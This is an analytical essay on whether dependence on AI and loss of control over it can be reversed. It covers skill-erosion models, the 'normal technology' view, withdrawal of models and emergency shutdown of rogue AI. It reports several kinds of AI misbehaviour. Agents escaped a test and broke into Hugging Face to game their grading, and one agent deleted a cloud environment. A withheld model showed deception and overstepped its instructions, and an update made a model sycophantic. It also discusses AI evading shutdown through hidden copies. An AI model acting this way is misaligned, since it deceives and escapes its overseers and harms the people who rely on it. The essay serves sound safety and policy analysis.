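In Battu's model, AI use is set from outside, as if by a government or an employer. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), people choose whether to use AI by copying others who do better. The driver is the benefit of AI-assisted work, b, which would fall if AI became less capable. People who work without AI earn an amount equal to their skill, which is at most 1. People who use AI earn b − cx, where x is the share of people using it and cx is the loss of originality when many people produce similar work with similar tools.

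In the simplest version everyone has the same skill, which settles at 1 − x, so the advantage of using AI is

b − cx − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x.

With c = 0.25, when nobody else uses AI, it is worth using only if its benefit, b, is above 1. When everyone uses it, it remains worth using as long as b is above 0.25, because people have lost the skills they would need to do better alone. Frigerio and colleagues also let people occasionally switch at random, which brings the two thresholds closer. AI use then jumps up when b reaches about 0.925 and drops back only when b has fallen to about 0.325, a fall of 65 per cent.

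Loss of originality narrows this loop. Without it, the return threshold in the same equation would be only about 0.09. If c were above 0.98, the two thresholds would merge and the hysteresis would disappear. Developers who make AI output more varied therefore improve the work but also weaken one of the forces that would lead people to give AI up.

The thresholds of 0.925 and 0.325 assume that everyone has the same average skill, but people who work without AI stay in practice. Frigerio and colleagues built a fuller version of the model in which each person's skill depends on their own history. AI users then compare themselves with colleagues who are still good at the job, so working without AI stays attractive for longer as AI spreads and becomes attractive again sooner as AI's benefit falls. When skills change about as fast as people's choices, AI use jumps up when its benefit reaches 0.96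 and drops back when the benefit falls to 0.79, a fall of 18 per cent instead of 65. Simulations of 4,000 people gave similar results.

The width of the hysteresis loop therefore depends heavily on how long people stick with one way of working. Suppose an unpractised skill halves in three months. If people change their minds every few days, everyone's skill stays close to the average and the loop is nearly as wide as in the simple version. If their choices last a little over four months, the thresholds are those of the fuller version, 0.96 and 0.79. If their choices last about a year, the hysteresis vanishes. However, long-lasting choices also divide people into a highly skilled group and a group that can do little without AI.

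In both versions, skill returns whenever people practise. If AI disappeared, everyone would have to work without it and would regain their skill after a lag. The hysteresis arises only because people can still choose AI, and those who have lost their skills would do worse at first without it. A cut in capability could therefore fail to restore skill where a complete withdrawal of AI would succeed.

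### How long a temporary advantage must last

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a closely related model to work out what happens to the first people who give up AI. They start with almost no skill and earn little. They improve with practice, and others may begin to copy them, but they may also lose patience and go back to AI. Independent work spreads only if each of them wins over more than one AI user before going back. Lambiotte shows that this happens if their skill, averaged over the time they work without AI, is greater than the benefit of AI.

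A simplified case shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose people relearn at a rate λ and go back to AI at a constant rate k. Their average skill while they hold out is then

λ/(λ + k).

With λ = 0.2 and k = 0.5, the threshold is 0.29. It rises to 0.32 in Lambiotte's full calculation because people who have regained more skill are less likely to go back to AI. A population of experts takes up AI only when its benefit exceeds 1, because it has to outperform their own work. At any benefit between 0.32 and 1, people may end up either with AI or without it.

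Faster relearning makes it easier to return. If people relearn twice as fast, the return threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.49. Slower forgetting does not change the threshold, because it applies to a population that has already lost its skills. Loss of originality again narrows the loop. If it lowers the benefit of AI by 0.15 when everyone uses AI, the return threshold also rises by 0.15.

Lambiotte also asks how long a temporary advantage for AI, such as low prices, must last for people to keep using it afterwards. In these simulations, 2 per cent of decisions are random, which puts the thresholds at 0.82 and 0.48. The benefit starts at 0.6 with few people using AI, jumps to 1.2 for a time, and then returns to 0.6. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, skills take about five weeks to adapt. When the advantage lasted 15 weeks, all 20 simulated populations returned to working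 mostly without AI. When it lasted 16 weeks, 30 per cent of the populations stayed with AI, and at 17 weeks or more all of them did.

This limit resembles the one on how long warming can overshoot an ice sheet's threshold. It ranges from 37 weeks when skills fade four times more slowly than in the main example to 11 weeks when they fade four times faster. It also depends on how quickly AI use spreads. When only 0.5 per cent of decisions are random, fewer people use AI at the outset, and the limit rises from 16 weeks to about 24.

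Lambiotte did not fit the model to data and chose the weekly rhythm only as an illustration, so these figures are not forecasts. If people reconsidered once a year and skills took five years to adapt, the limit would be 16 years instead of 16 weeks. The results also depend on how fast the benefit changes. When its rise and fall each took about 70 years, AI use passed one half at a benefit of 0.86 on the way up and 0.45 on the way down. When each took about two years, the values were 1.11 and 0.19. Most of the gap in the faster case is lag, so anyone who watched AI boom and decline within a few years could greatly overestimate the hysteresis.

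Average skill is a poor guide to whether people will go back to working without AI. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70 per cent used AI and the average skill was 0.6. Some populations gave up AI entirely and others ended with everyone using it, depending on who had the skills. A given amount of skill had about three times as much effect on the outcome if it belonged to people who worked without AI, partly because the skills of AI users kept fading.

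People in this model copy whatever works best at the moment. They do not plan ahead, and nobody coordinates them. A company could change the outcome by paying its staff while they relearned, and a school could do so by banning AI for long enough. Such measures would get people through the period when giving up AI leaves them worse off, and their regained skill would then keep the change in place. Removing fish from a lake works in much the same way.

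### Does recovery take centuries?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a much bolder claim. They write that a society which delegated its work to AI for a decade would need centuries without AI to recover. Their equation for human capability, H, is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, α is the speed of learning and β is the speed of forgetting. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people learn a little even when they start from nothing.

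Park and colleagues give the timescale of recovery as 1/(αε), or 100/α. With α = 0.05, they put the time needed to regain half of full capability at about 2,000 units. Their equation gives a much shorter time. With AI fully removed, D is zero and the equation becomes

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

The time it takes H to rise from 0 to one half is then

t = ln(102)/(1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α,

which is about 92 units when α = 0.05. The figure of 2,000 is the time a full recovery would take if it continued at its initial pace. But in this equation people learn faster as they become more capable, so the slow start does not last. Elsewhere in the same paper, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 78 units, which agrees with the equation if recovery to one half starts from H = 0.01.

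Recovery is not necessarily slower than the original loss. If people delegated everything, capability would fall by 99 per cent in about 4.6/β. If learning and forgetting are equally fast, regaining half of that capability therefore takes about as long as the 99 per cent loss.

The claim about centuries also does not follow from the values that Park and colleagues estimated from international school mathematics scores, α = 0.013 and β = 0.004. If these are yearly rates, as the data suggest, regaining half of full capability from nothing would take about 350 years. But a decade of complete delegation would reduce capability by only about 4 per cent, so people would not be starting from anywhere near nothing.

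Dependence persists in this model because people keep delegating. Park and colleagues assume that delegation grows whenever AI is more capable than people, and that social pressure increases it further. Once people have lost their capability and delegate everything, they get no practice, and any AI still looks better than doing the work themselves. This state is stable at every level of AI capability, so making AI less capable would never end it. Taken literally, the equations imply that people would go on delegating everything to an AI that could do nothing, because everyone else did, which is hard to believe. If people removed the AI instead of weakening it, they would have to do the work themselves and would start to learn again.

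The model does support the more modest conclusion that regular practice without AI helps preserve human capability. In simulations where AI was 90 per cent as capable as a fully skilled person, human capability settled at about 0.16, compared with about 0.31 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI. Interruptions to the AI service helped for the same reason, and capability was 2.7 times as high when AI was unavailable a quarter of the time as when there were no interruptions.

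Park and colleagues also report that human capability collapses once AI is about 85 per cent as capable as people. They estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, had already reached 86 per cent on professional tests, and that later models had reached 94 to 96 per cent. The 85 per cent figure comes from simulations in which random variation pushes people out of skilled independence early. In their equations, that state remains stable until AI fully matches people. They accept that existing evidence supports their forgetting rates, which come from studies of students, doctors, pilots and drivers, but does not establish that there is a threshold or two stable states.

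### When lost skill becomes lost control

These models describe how well people do ordinary work, and none of them includes people's ability to correct, replace or stop AI systems. Someone who can no longer write a report without AI can still switch the AI off, and a company whose accountants all rely on one AI system can replace it with another. Even a permanent loss of skill therefore does not by itself mean that people have lost control over AI.

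Dependence on AI can lead to a loss of control. People who have stopped doing a task may no longer notice when AI does it badly. Engineers who have never run a power grid by hand may be unable to take over when they need to.

In Battu's model, the rate at which people find their way out of an outdated routine is roughly proportional to e^(−c/z), where z is their capacity and c is larger for bigger changes. Halving capacity squares this factor, so a factor of 1/10 becomes 1/100. People could go on doing familiar work well while losing most of their ability to deal with something new, such as an AI system that had begun to behave unexpectedly, and the decline might stay hidden until they needed that ability.

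Control may also depend on relatively few people. If most of a population relied on AI but its inspectors, security engineers and grid operators stayed in practice, people could still correct or stop AI systems, even if the average level of skill were very low. They might be unable to do so if there were plenty of skilled people but none in the jobs that matter. The divided population that Frigerio and colleagues describe could end up in either situation.

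Dependence could also cause a withdrawal to fail after it had begun. With Lambiotte's illustrative rates, people who gave up AI would regain half of a lost skill in three and a half weeks and 95 per cent of it in fifteen weeks. A marketing department could probably manage in the meantime, but a hospital could not stop reading scans for that long. If the public demanded the AI back before staff had relearned their jobs, the withdrawal would end and the skills would fade again. This could happen without hysteresis, because an ordinary lag is enough if people cannot wait for it to pass. Hospitals could shorten the wait by keeping some staff in practice, or they could give up AI a few hospitals at a time and send patients elsewhere while their staff relearned, if the danger from the AI allowed the delay.

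## The view that people could take control back

A hospital has a way to manage without its AI if some of its staff keep practicing the work themselves. Some researchers expect people to find a way to recover from most failures, even where nobody has planned one. They point out that AI still depends on people for everything it runs on, and that people can notice when something has gone wrong and deliberately change it.

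### Machines that somebody has to keep running

Whereas algae in a green lake can live on sunlight and the phosphorus already in the mud, AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips, cooling and buildings. If people stopped providing these supplies, every AI system would stop, whatever its goals. An AI system that resisted correction therefore could not keep control forever unless machines could run the power stations and chip factories without people. In the lake model, this means the driver can reach the return threshold.

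The weakness in this view is that no single company or government could cut off every data centre, though humanity as a whole could. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that even within the United States, neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator. Officials might not know where the system was running, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres going after they lost their grid connection. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic way to shut the system down would be through the courts.

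*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what people need in order to intervene. They must be able to see what an AI system is doing and trace it to its source, someone must have real authority to act, and essential services must keep running while the system is off. Even a government that owned every power station might be unable to keep those services running without the system.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends making supplies of food, medicine and electricity more robust in advance, partly because officials will be more willing to order an emergency shutdown if they know the country can withstand it. Such preparations might also deter an AI system from attempting a takeover by making success look less likely. Without them, recovery would be slower, more expensive and less likely to succeed.

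### An exact copy of the past

A trained AI model is a long list of numbers stored in files. A developer who saved those files a year ago can reload them to get exactly the same model, and can check that no number has changed. The restored model contains no information about what its successor did, unless someone connects it to records the successor left. A lake can't be restored this way because its mud and fish carry the effects of every year since the pollution began.

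Much of what AI changes is software, which people can often rebuild. Chin and colleagues describe how Kiro, an AI agent that Amazon uses for programming, deleted and rewrote the environment of one of the company's cloud services in December 2025. The outage ended after more than 13 hours.

Only someone who has the files can restore a model. Early in 2026 Stella Laurenzo, the AI director of the chip maker AMD, reported that an update had made Anthropic's model Claude much worse at her team's work, so that it took 80 times as many requests to produce poorer results. A customer can complain or change supplier, but only the developer can undo the update. Restoring an old version also doesn't remove copies of the new one that have spread elsewhere. If the old version had a dangerous tendency that nobody had noticed, restoring it brings the tendency back.

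The larger difficulty is that restoring a saved model only returns the driver to its old value, and under hysteresis the state may not follow. The old model would be running in a world where the newer one had already made payments, revealed passwords or replaced staff.

Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 trial by Gauthier's team with about 5,000 users of the social network X. When users switched on a feed in which an AI system ranks the posts, their political attitudes became more conservative and they started following more right-wing accounts. Going back to a chronological feed withdrew the AI easily and completely, but it did not restore their earlier views, perhaps because the feed still showed them the accounts they had begun to follow. A longer trial would be needed to tell whether their views had changed permanently or would slowly change back.

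### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that people can stay in control of AI. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The word does not mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

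Narayanan and Kapoor separate an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. People who fear a permanent loss of control tend to assume that very capable systems will become powerful, so they concentrate on giving those systems safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what AI systems have access to, so that capability could keep rising without the systems gaining that much power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many of these limits lie outside the AI system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. For example, if a bank requires two employees to approve every large payment, an AI system could not change that rule by improving its own software.

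They also expect AI to spread over decades, because organisations have to learn how to use it and have good reason to be careful. For example, one tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factories first had to be redesigned. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. AI use has grown a great deal since then.

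Slow change gives people time to notice problems, but it does not prevent hysteresis. In Garbe and colleagues' simulations, Antarctica warmed extremely slowly, yet the ice needed a colder climate to return than it had needed to survive. Slow adoption may also mean slow withdrawal. Once owners had rebuilt their factories around electric motors, going back to steam would have meant rebuilding them again. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that a gradual impact does not show that AI resembles earlier technologies, although it accepts that their policy conclusions may be right.

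Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI systems through audits, monitoring, strict limits on access, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit. They oppose having a person approve every action because they expect that the person would soon approve everything without looking, or that less careful competitors would win. They also want systems in which "state-changing actions are reversible, allowing humans to retain meaningful control", an idea they borrow from research on how people use computers.

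This is advice to designers, not a claim that people could reverse any loss of control. Designers can easily follow it for a system that edits documents, because the system can keep old versions, but following it is much harder for a system that sends emails. A missile strike cannot be undone, but Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis.

Their confidence depends partly on a prediction that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. A system that could do this might talk its operators out of switching it off. Chin and colleagues cite debates in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic facts about the person it was addressing. But people lose nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so this is weak evidence about whether AI could persuade them to act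 against their own interests.

### Resilience, and what it leaves in place

Since people cannot foresee every harm from AI, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should aim for resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage and adapt. They recommend more technical expertise in government, early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. All of these would help whether or not AI turned out to be a normal technology.

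They also favour competition between developers and the open release of models, so that a flaw in one company's model would not affect everyone. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so a government that changed course after a release would have fewer options than one that had waited.

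The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that governments could not keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading for long. Nuclear weapons require hard-to-obtain enriched uranium, whereas the main techniques for building AI are widely known and rivals can catch up within months. If that is right, governments would also struggle to withdraw those capabilities later. Narayanan and Kapoor's hopes of recovery therefore depend mostly on rebuilding the controls around AI rather than removing the AI. They concede that the United States government is not good at the patient, coordinated work this would take.

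### The escapes of 2026

In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also say they had paid too little attention to the risks of AI systems still being developed or tested, and had underestimated how fast AI would improve at tasks such as hacking.

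These concessions are significant because the original essay argued that an AI system would have to prove itself reliable in less important work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access without anyone giving it to them.

Kapoor and Narayanan nevertheless think the incidents support their view in one respect. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, so people found out while the harm was still small, and the public reacted fiercely. They add that known methods of control would have prevented the break-in, though more capable agents will require better ones.

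This is reasonable evidence about the agents of 2026, but it includes only the failures people have discovered. OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, before the Hugging Face break-in, but the details came out only afterwards. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If agents become better at hiding, people who would react fiercely may not find out in time.

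### Pushing back on purpose

When people see a harm and act against it, they add a stabilising feedback, as thin sea ice does by letting heat escape in winter. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. Scientists noticed that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and it is gradually recovering. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, financial regulators introduced new circuit breakers for markets. The self-driving car company Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, a more cautious rival.

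Simple fold models leave this feedback out, because they treat the driver as something set from outside. It can be added to the equation for a system just past a fold:

dx/dt = m + x² − kx.

Here x is the amount of control people have lost, counted from the point at which they could first notice, m is how far AI use exceeds its threshold, and k is the strength of their response. With no response and m = 0.04, the loss grows without limit. A response can hold it at a fixed level only if

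k ≥ 2√m = 0.4.

Suppose k, the strength of the response, is 0.5. The loss then settles at 0.1 if people begin to respond before it reaches 0.4, which takes about 5.5 units of time without a response. Doubling k to 1 would raise that limit from 0.4 to 0.96 but give people only 1.3 more units of time, because the loss speeds up as it grows. It is therefore hard to make up for a late start with greater effort. To regain the last 0.1, people would also have to cut AI use back to its threshold.

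The numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive the outcome can be to the strength of the response. If the response weakened by just over a fifth, k would drop below 0.4, and the loss would keep growing even though people had started responding in time.

Loss of control over AI could weaken the institutions that have to respond to it, whereas the thinning of the ozone layer did not make it harder for diplomats to negotiate. *Engineering a Safer World* compares the process to a vicious cycle. McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argues that organisations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to object. For McKee, people are in control only if someone can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and reverse what was done, and has something to lose by failing to do so.

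A response may also be slow because the cause of the harm is unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast cars with social media. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and if it was, its maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, and regulators have been slow to act.

Too strong a response can also do damage. Chin and colleagues imagine a government whose AI system for monitoring a border becomes unreliable. The government sends in troops while engineers repair the system. The neighbouring country mistakes this for an attack, and a war starts because of a fault that technicians could have fixed.

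Competition can hold back a response even when everyone sees the problem. McKee notes that in September 2026 the leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. McKee is more hopeful about smaller steps. In a survey of fifty older safeguards, almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. An AI company could start by publishing how long it takes to build its systems and to check them. Outsiders could then see whether checking was falling behind, though this would not stop a dangerous system.

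### Failures that die away

Chin and colleagues regard losing control as an ordinary event, as when people miss trains, companies damage goods or governments lose elections. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them, so someone can lose control over a small matter while keeping it over a larger one. If a delivery company's lorry skids off the road, for example, the company can send another.

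They think the important question is whether a failure dies away or grows. In their view, people could recover from a loss of control caused by AI, but "only if systems exist at every relevant goal level" to absorb the failure, reset and rebuild. A hospital whose AI had become unsafe might need to send patients elsewhere, postpone routine scans and retrain its radiologists. A national health service would need its own arrangements in case many hospitals failed at once.

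The *Titanic* shows why one level of protection is not enough. The ship could stay afloat with four watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened more than four. Most of the passengers might still have reached New York with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation.

Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps, as they might promote an employee. If an AI system starts to do worse than whatever it replaced, they should return it to its previous role. They should also keep a plan for working without AI. These measures would prevent much of the dependence that Lambiotte and others describe, but they cost money, and the benefit appears only when something goes wrong.

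Amazon may have moved in the other direction. It cut many office jobs and required most of its engineers to use Kiro, and in March 2026 its online shop failed several times within days. Internal documents linked the failures to changes made with AI, though the company disputed that its AI tools were to blame. Whatever the cause, an organisation that cuts staff has fewer people to rebuild its software when it fails.

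Levels of protection also help less if they all fail together. By late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88 per cent of the business market for access to language models. A hospital and its backup hospital might therefore rely on the same model, with the same faults.

Chin and colleagues accept that in extreme cases a loss of control "may be irreversible". They are referring to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which could leave humanity unable to choose its own goals. They also set aside AI systems that could completely undermine human oversight, against which strengthening human institutions would not be enough. Their conditions are a useful guide to what an organisation should have in place before it relies on AI, but they do not show how often organisations meet them, or whether people could do so while an AI system was working to stop them.

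### Where the views part

Several of these disputes are about facts that people can check. Governments can find out whether they have the authority to shut down a data centre and how long its backup power lasts. Companies can test whether their monitoring catches agents that try to hide. Researchers can follow people for longer after an AI system is removed to see whether its effects fade.

People who agree on the facts can still compare AI to different things, so it is harder to settle whether AI is similar enough to electricity for history to be a guide. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly. How much harm a government should accept from a shutdown to avoid a greater danger depends partly on values.

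The disagreement about reversibility is mainly about two factual questions. The first is whether people can withdraw AI when they need to. Those who expect a permanent loss think a capable system would prevent withdrawal, while those who expect recovery point to the machines and files that people still hold. The second is whether human ability returns once AI is gone. If ability does not return, even a successful withdrawal could leave people unable to do the work they had handed over, or to judge when it was safe to use AI again.

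## Can AI capability and deployment be withdrawn?

A company can, within about a day, switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. No government can remove researchers' knowledge of how to build a model. A whole society could cut back its use of AI, but many companies and governments would have to act together, and people would have to manage without it in the meantime.

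| What people might withdraw | Who can act | How fast | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's hosted model, which users reach over the internet | The company, or a government that orders it to | Hours to days | What the model has already done, and similar models elsewhere |
| A model that people have downloaded | Everyone who holds a copy | Minutes to take down the official download, perhaps never for the copies | Private copies |
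| Published knowledge of how to build models | Nobody | Never | The knowledge, though governments can still restrict chips |
| Society's use of AI | Companies, customers and governments together | Probably years, or days in an emergency at great cost | Any use that people refuse or cannot afford to give up |

### Four days in April

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began updating GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reversed the update. By Sunday 27 April its staff could see that something was wrong, and late that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which they still had. The switch took about 24 hours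 because they wanted to keep the service stable.

The episode lasted about four days from the end of the rollout, and OpenAI took roughly half of that time to discover the problem. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automated tests looked good and a small group of trial users liked the new version. It had also begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI was relying on approval from the people the model flattered, which was a poor way to detect the problem. Any AI system that pleases its users while harming them could go unnoticed in the same way.

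The rollback restored the model, but it could not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

### A removal that lasted five days

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from each ChatGPT account as soon as that account received the new model. Willison (2025) noted that users had no notice period. Many users were furious, and some grieved. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author credited GPT-4o with help through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back for paying customers, and they had it by 12 August. Oliver Sourbut had predicted that emotional attachment would be among the first serious obstacles to switching AI off.

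The company tried again six months later, with two weeks' notice and after making its newer models warmer and easier to customise. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure may understate the attachment, because only paying users could choose it, and 0.1 per cent of hundreds of millions of users is still hundreds of thousands of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were making their own substitutes. OpenAI withdrew the model only from ChatGPT and continued to offer it to software developers, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

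OpenAI was technically able to remove GPT-4o both times, but in August it chose to restore the model rather than endure the protest. The second attempt suggests that notice and a good replacement make a withdrawal much easier to sustain. Both times, though, OpenAI was replacing an older model with more capable ones, so neither case shows whether people would accept a cut in capability.

### Stopping a model before its release

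On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking back for instructions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Withholding a model is much easier than withdrawing one in use. OpenAI gave up some expected sales when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before release, but nobody outside the company had built their work around the model or grown fond of it, and no customer had a copy. Customers could also use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched earlier the same month, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

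If AI does show hysteresis, that is another reason to stop early, because, as with a polluted lake, keeping the driver below its threshold takes a smaller sacrifice than undoing the damage later.

Withholding a model does not remove every danger, because the company can still run it internally. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without any public release. The delay may also be short. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026) records that OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

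### Copies that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download the files, change them and run them without an internet connection. If a developer later regrets the release, it can take down its download page within minutes and ask other websites to remove their copies, but it cannot find or delete the copies on other people's machines.

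Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. In the Act's definitions for AI systems, a withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new users, while a recall aims to get it back from existing users or disable it. Before the Commission makes a request, its AI Office may hold talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

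These powers can work well against a hosted model, because the provider controls the computers and has a strong reason to obey if it wants to keep doing business in Europe. But the Commission addresses its request to the provider, which no longer controls the copies once it has released the model's weights. Even if the provider obeyed in full, the model would still be running in thousands of places, many of them outside the EU. Authorities would then have to enforce the law against each user separately. Companies would probably comply, since they have reputations and money to lose, but a criminal group would have little reason to.

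Open-weight models also limit what people gain by withdrawing closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. So if every company switched off its closed models today, people could still download a model about as good as the best closed models of early September.

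Withdrawing a new closed model might therefore keep its abilities out of general circulation for only about three months. The delay could be longer if open-weight developers depend on closed models to train or test their own. Benchmark scores leave out much that matters in practice, such as how long a model can work without supervision, so the real gap could be longer or shorter than three months.

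Physical equipment is easier to withdraw than knowledge, since the main methods for building AI are already widely known. The largest models need many expensive chips to run at a useful speed, so a copy of one is of little use without them. Governments can inspect data centres and track shipments of chips, much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. These controls would not stop small models, which run on ordinary computers, and they would become less effective as chips improved and developers learned to do more with fewer of them.

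### A shutdown that nobody knew how to order

Stopping AI systems that had spread across many companies and countries would require shutting down much more than one model. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, ran in 2025 to find out how officials might respond. Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials, and each group played the US president's senior security advisers for two hours.

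The players first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They did not know who was responsible. A week later in the story, they heard that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

In every group, players questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown. They wanted to switch off the riskiest systems first, but did not know which those were or how to reach them. They had no list of such systems, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors instead. They also wanted estimates of the side effects. Many of the machines belonged to private companies and some came from abroad, so any shutdown would have needed the owners' and manufacturers' help.

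The right response also depended on who was to blame, which was uncertain. The players thought the United States should prepare for a wider military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly if a rogue AI had done it. They could hardly do both, and a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the chance of cooperation. Some measures made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of power and water systems.

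The exercises were discussions, and the designers wrote the agents' spread into the story, so the results don't show how likely such an event is. They are better evidence of what experienced people would find missing. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) find that there are also no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of substantial resources before anyone detects it.

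More drastic methods do not look dependable either. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue system. Each would be hard to carry out, uncertain to work or enormously destructive, so they are a poor substitute for preparation. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adds that an AI tool built to counter a rogue system would probably need as much freedom as that system, which would give people a second system to worry about.

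### Bigger switches do more damage

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts emergency measures into three classes by how much else they disrupt. The mildest measures affect one data centre at most, as when a developer isolates a misbehaving system. The middle class includes closing whole cloud regions or cutting parts of the network. The most severe measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

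Cutting the electricity would also leave most homes and many clinics without power before it stopped large data centres, which have backup generators. On 28 April 2025 almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Trains stopped, phones and card payments failed, and several people died, although engineers had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning. A power cut meant to stop AI might have to last much longer, at least until the generators ran out of fuel.

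The same work recommends treating accidents differently from systems that actively resist. In an accident, such as several trading programs driving one another into a crash, breaking the connection between the programs may be enough. Automatic circuit breakers, like those in stock exchanges and nuclear reactors, can do this quickly, and people can reset them afterwards. Against a system that adapts to each measure, officials would have to escalate deliberately and keep each restriction in place until they had checked that it was safe to lift.

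Lifting a restriction too early could waste the whole effort. A shutdown may only pause an AI system, and if a hidden copy restarts when the network returns, people will face the same problem again after already enduring one shutdown. The system might also have learned from its first failure. To be sure of success, people could replace the affected equipment or keep the restrictions in place indefinitely, but both would be extremely expensive.

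In the invented example of copies spreading between computers, any outbreak smaller than about 5,600 copies died out under the ordinary effort of removing 500 a week. This suggests that a shutdown may not always need to eliminate every copy. It would only have to bring the number below that level, much as managers can clear a lake's water without catching every fish. This works only if investigators can find the remaining copies and the copies do not change. The case for eliminating every copy is strongest when a system can hide and wait.

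### What it costs to do without

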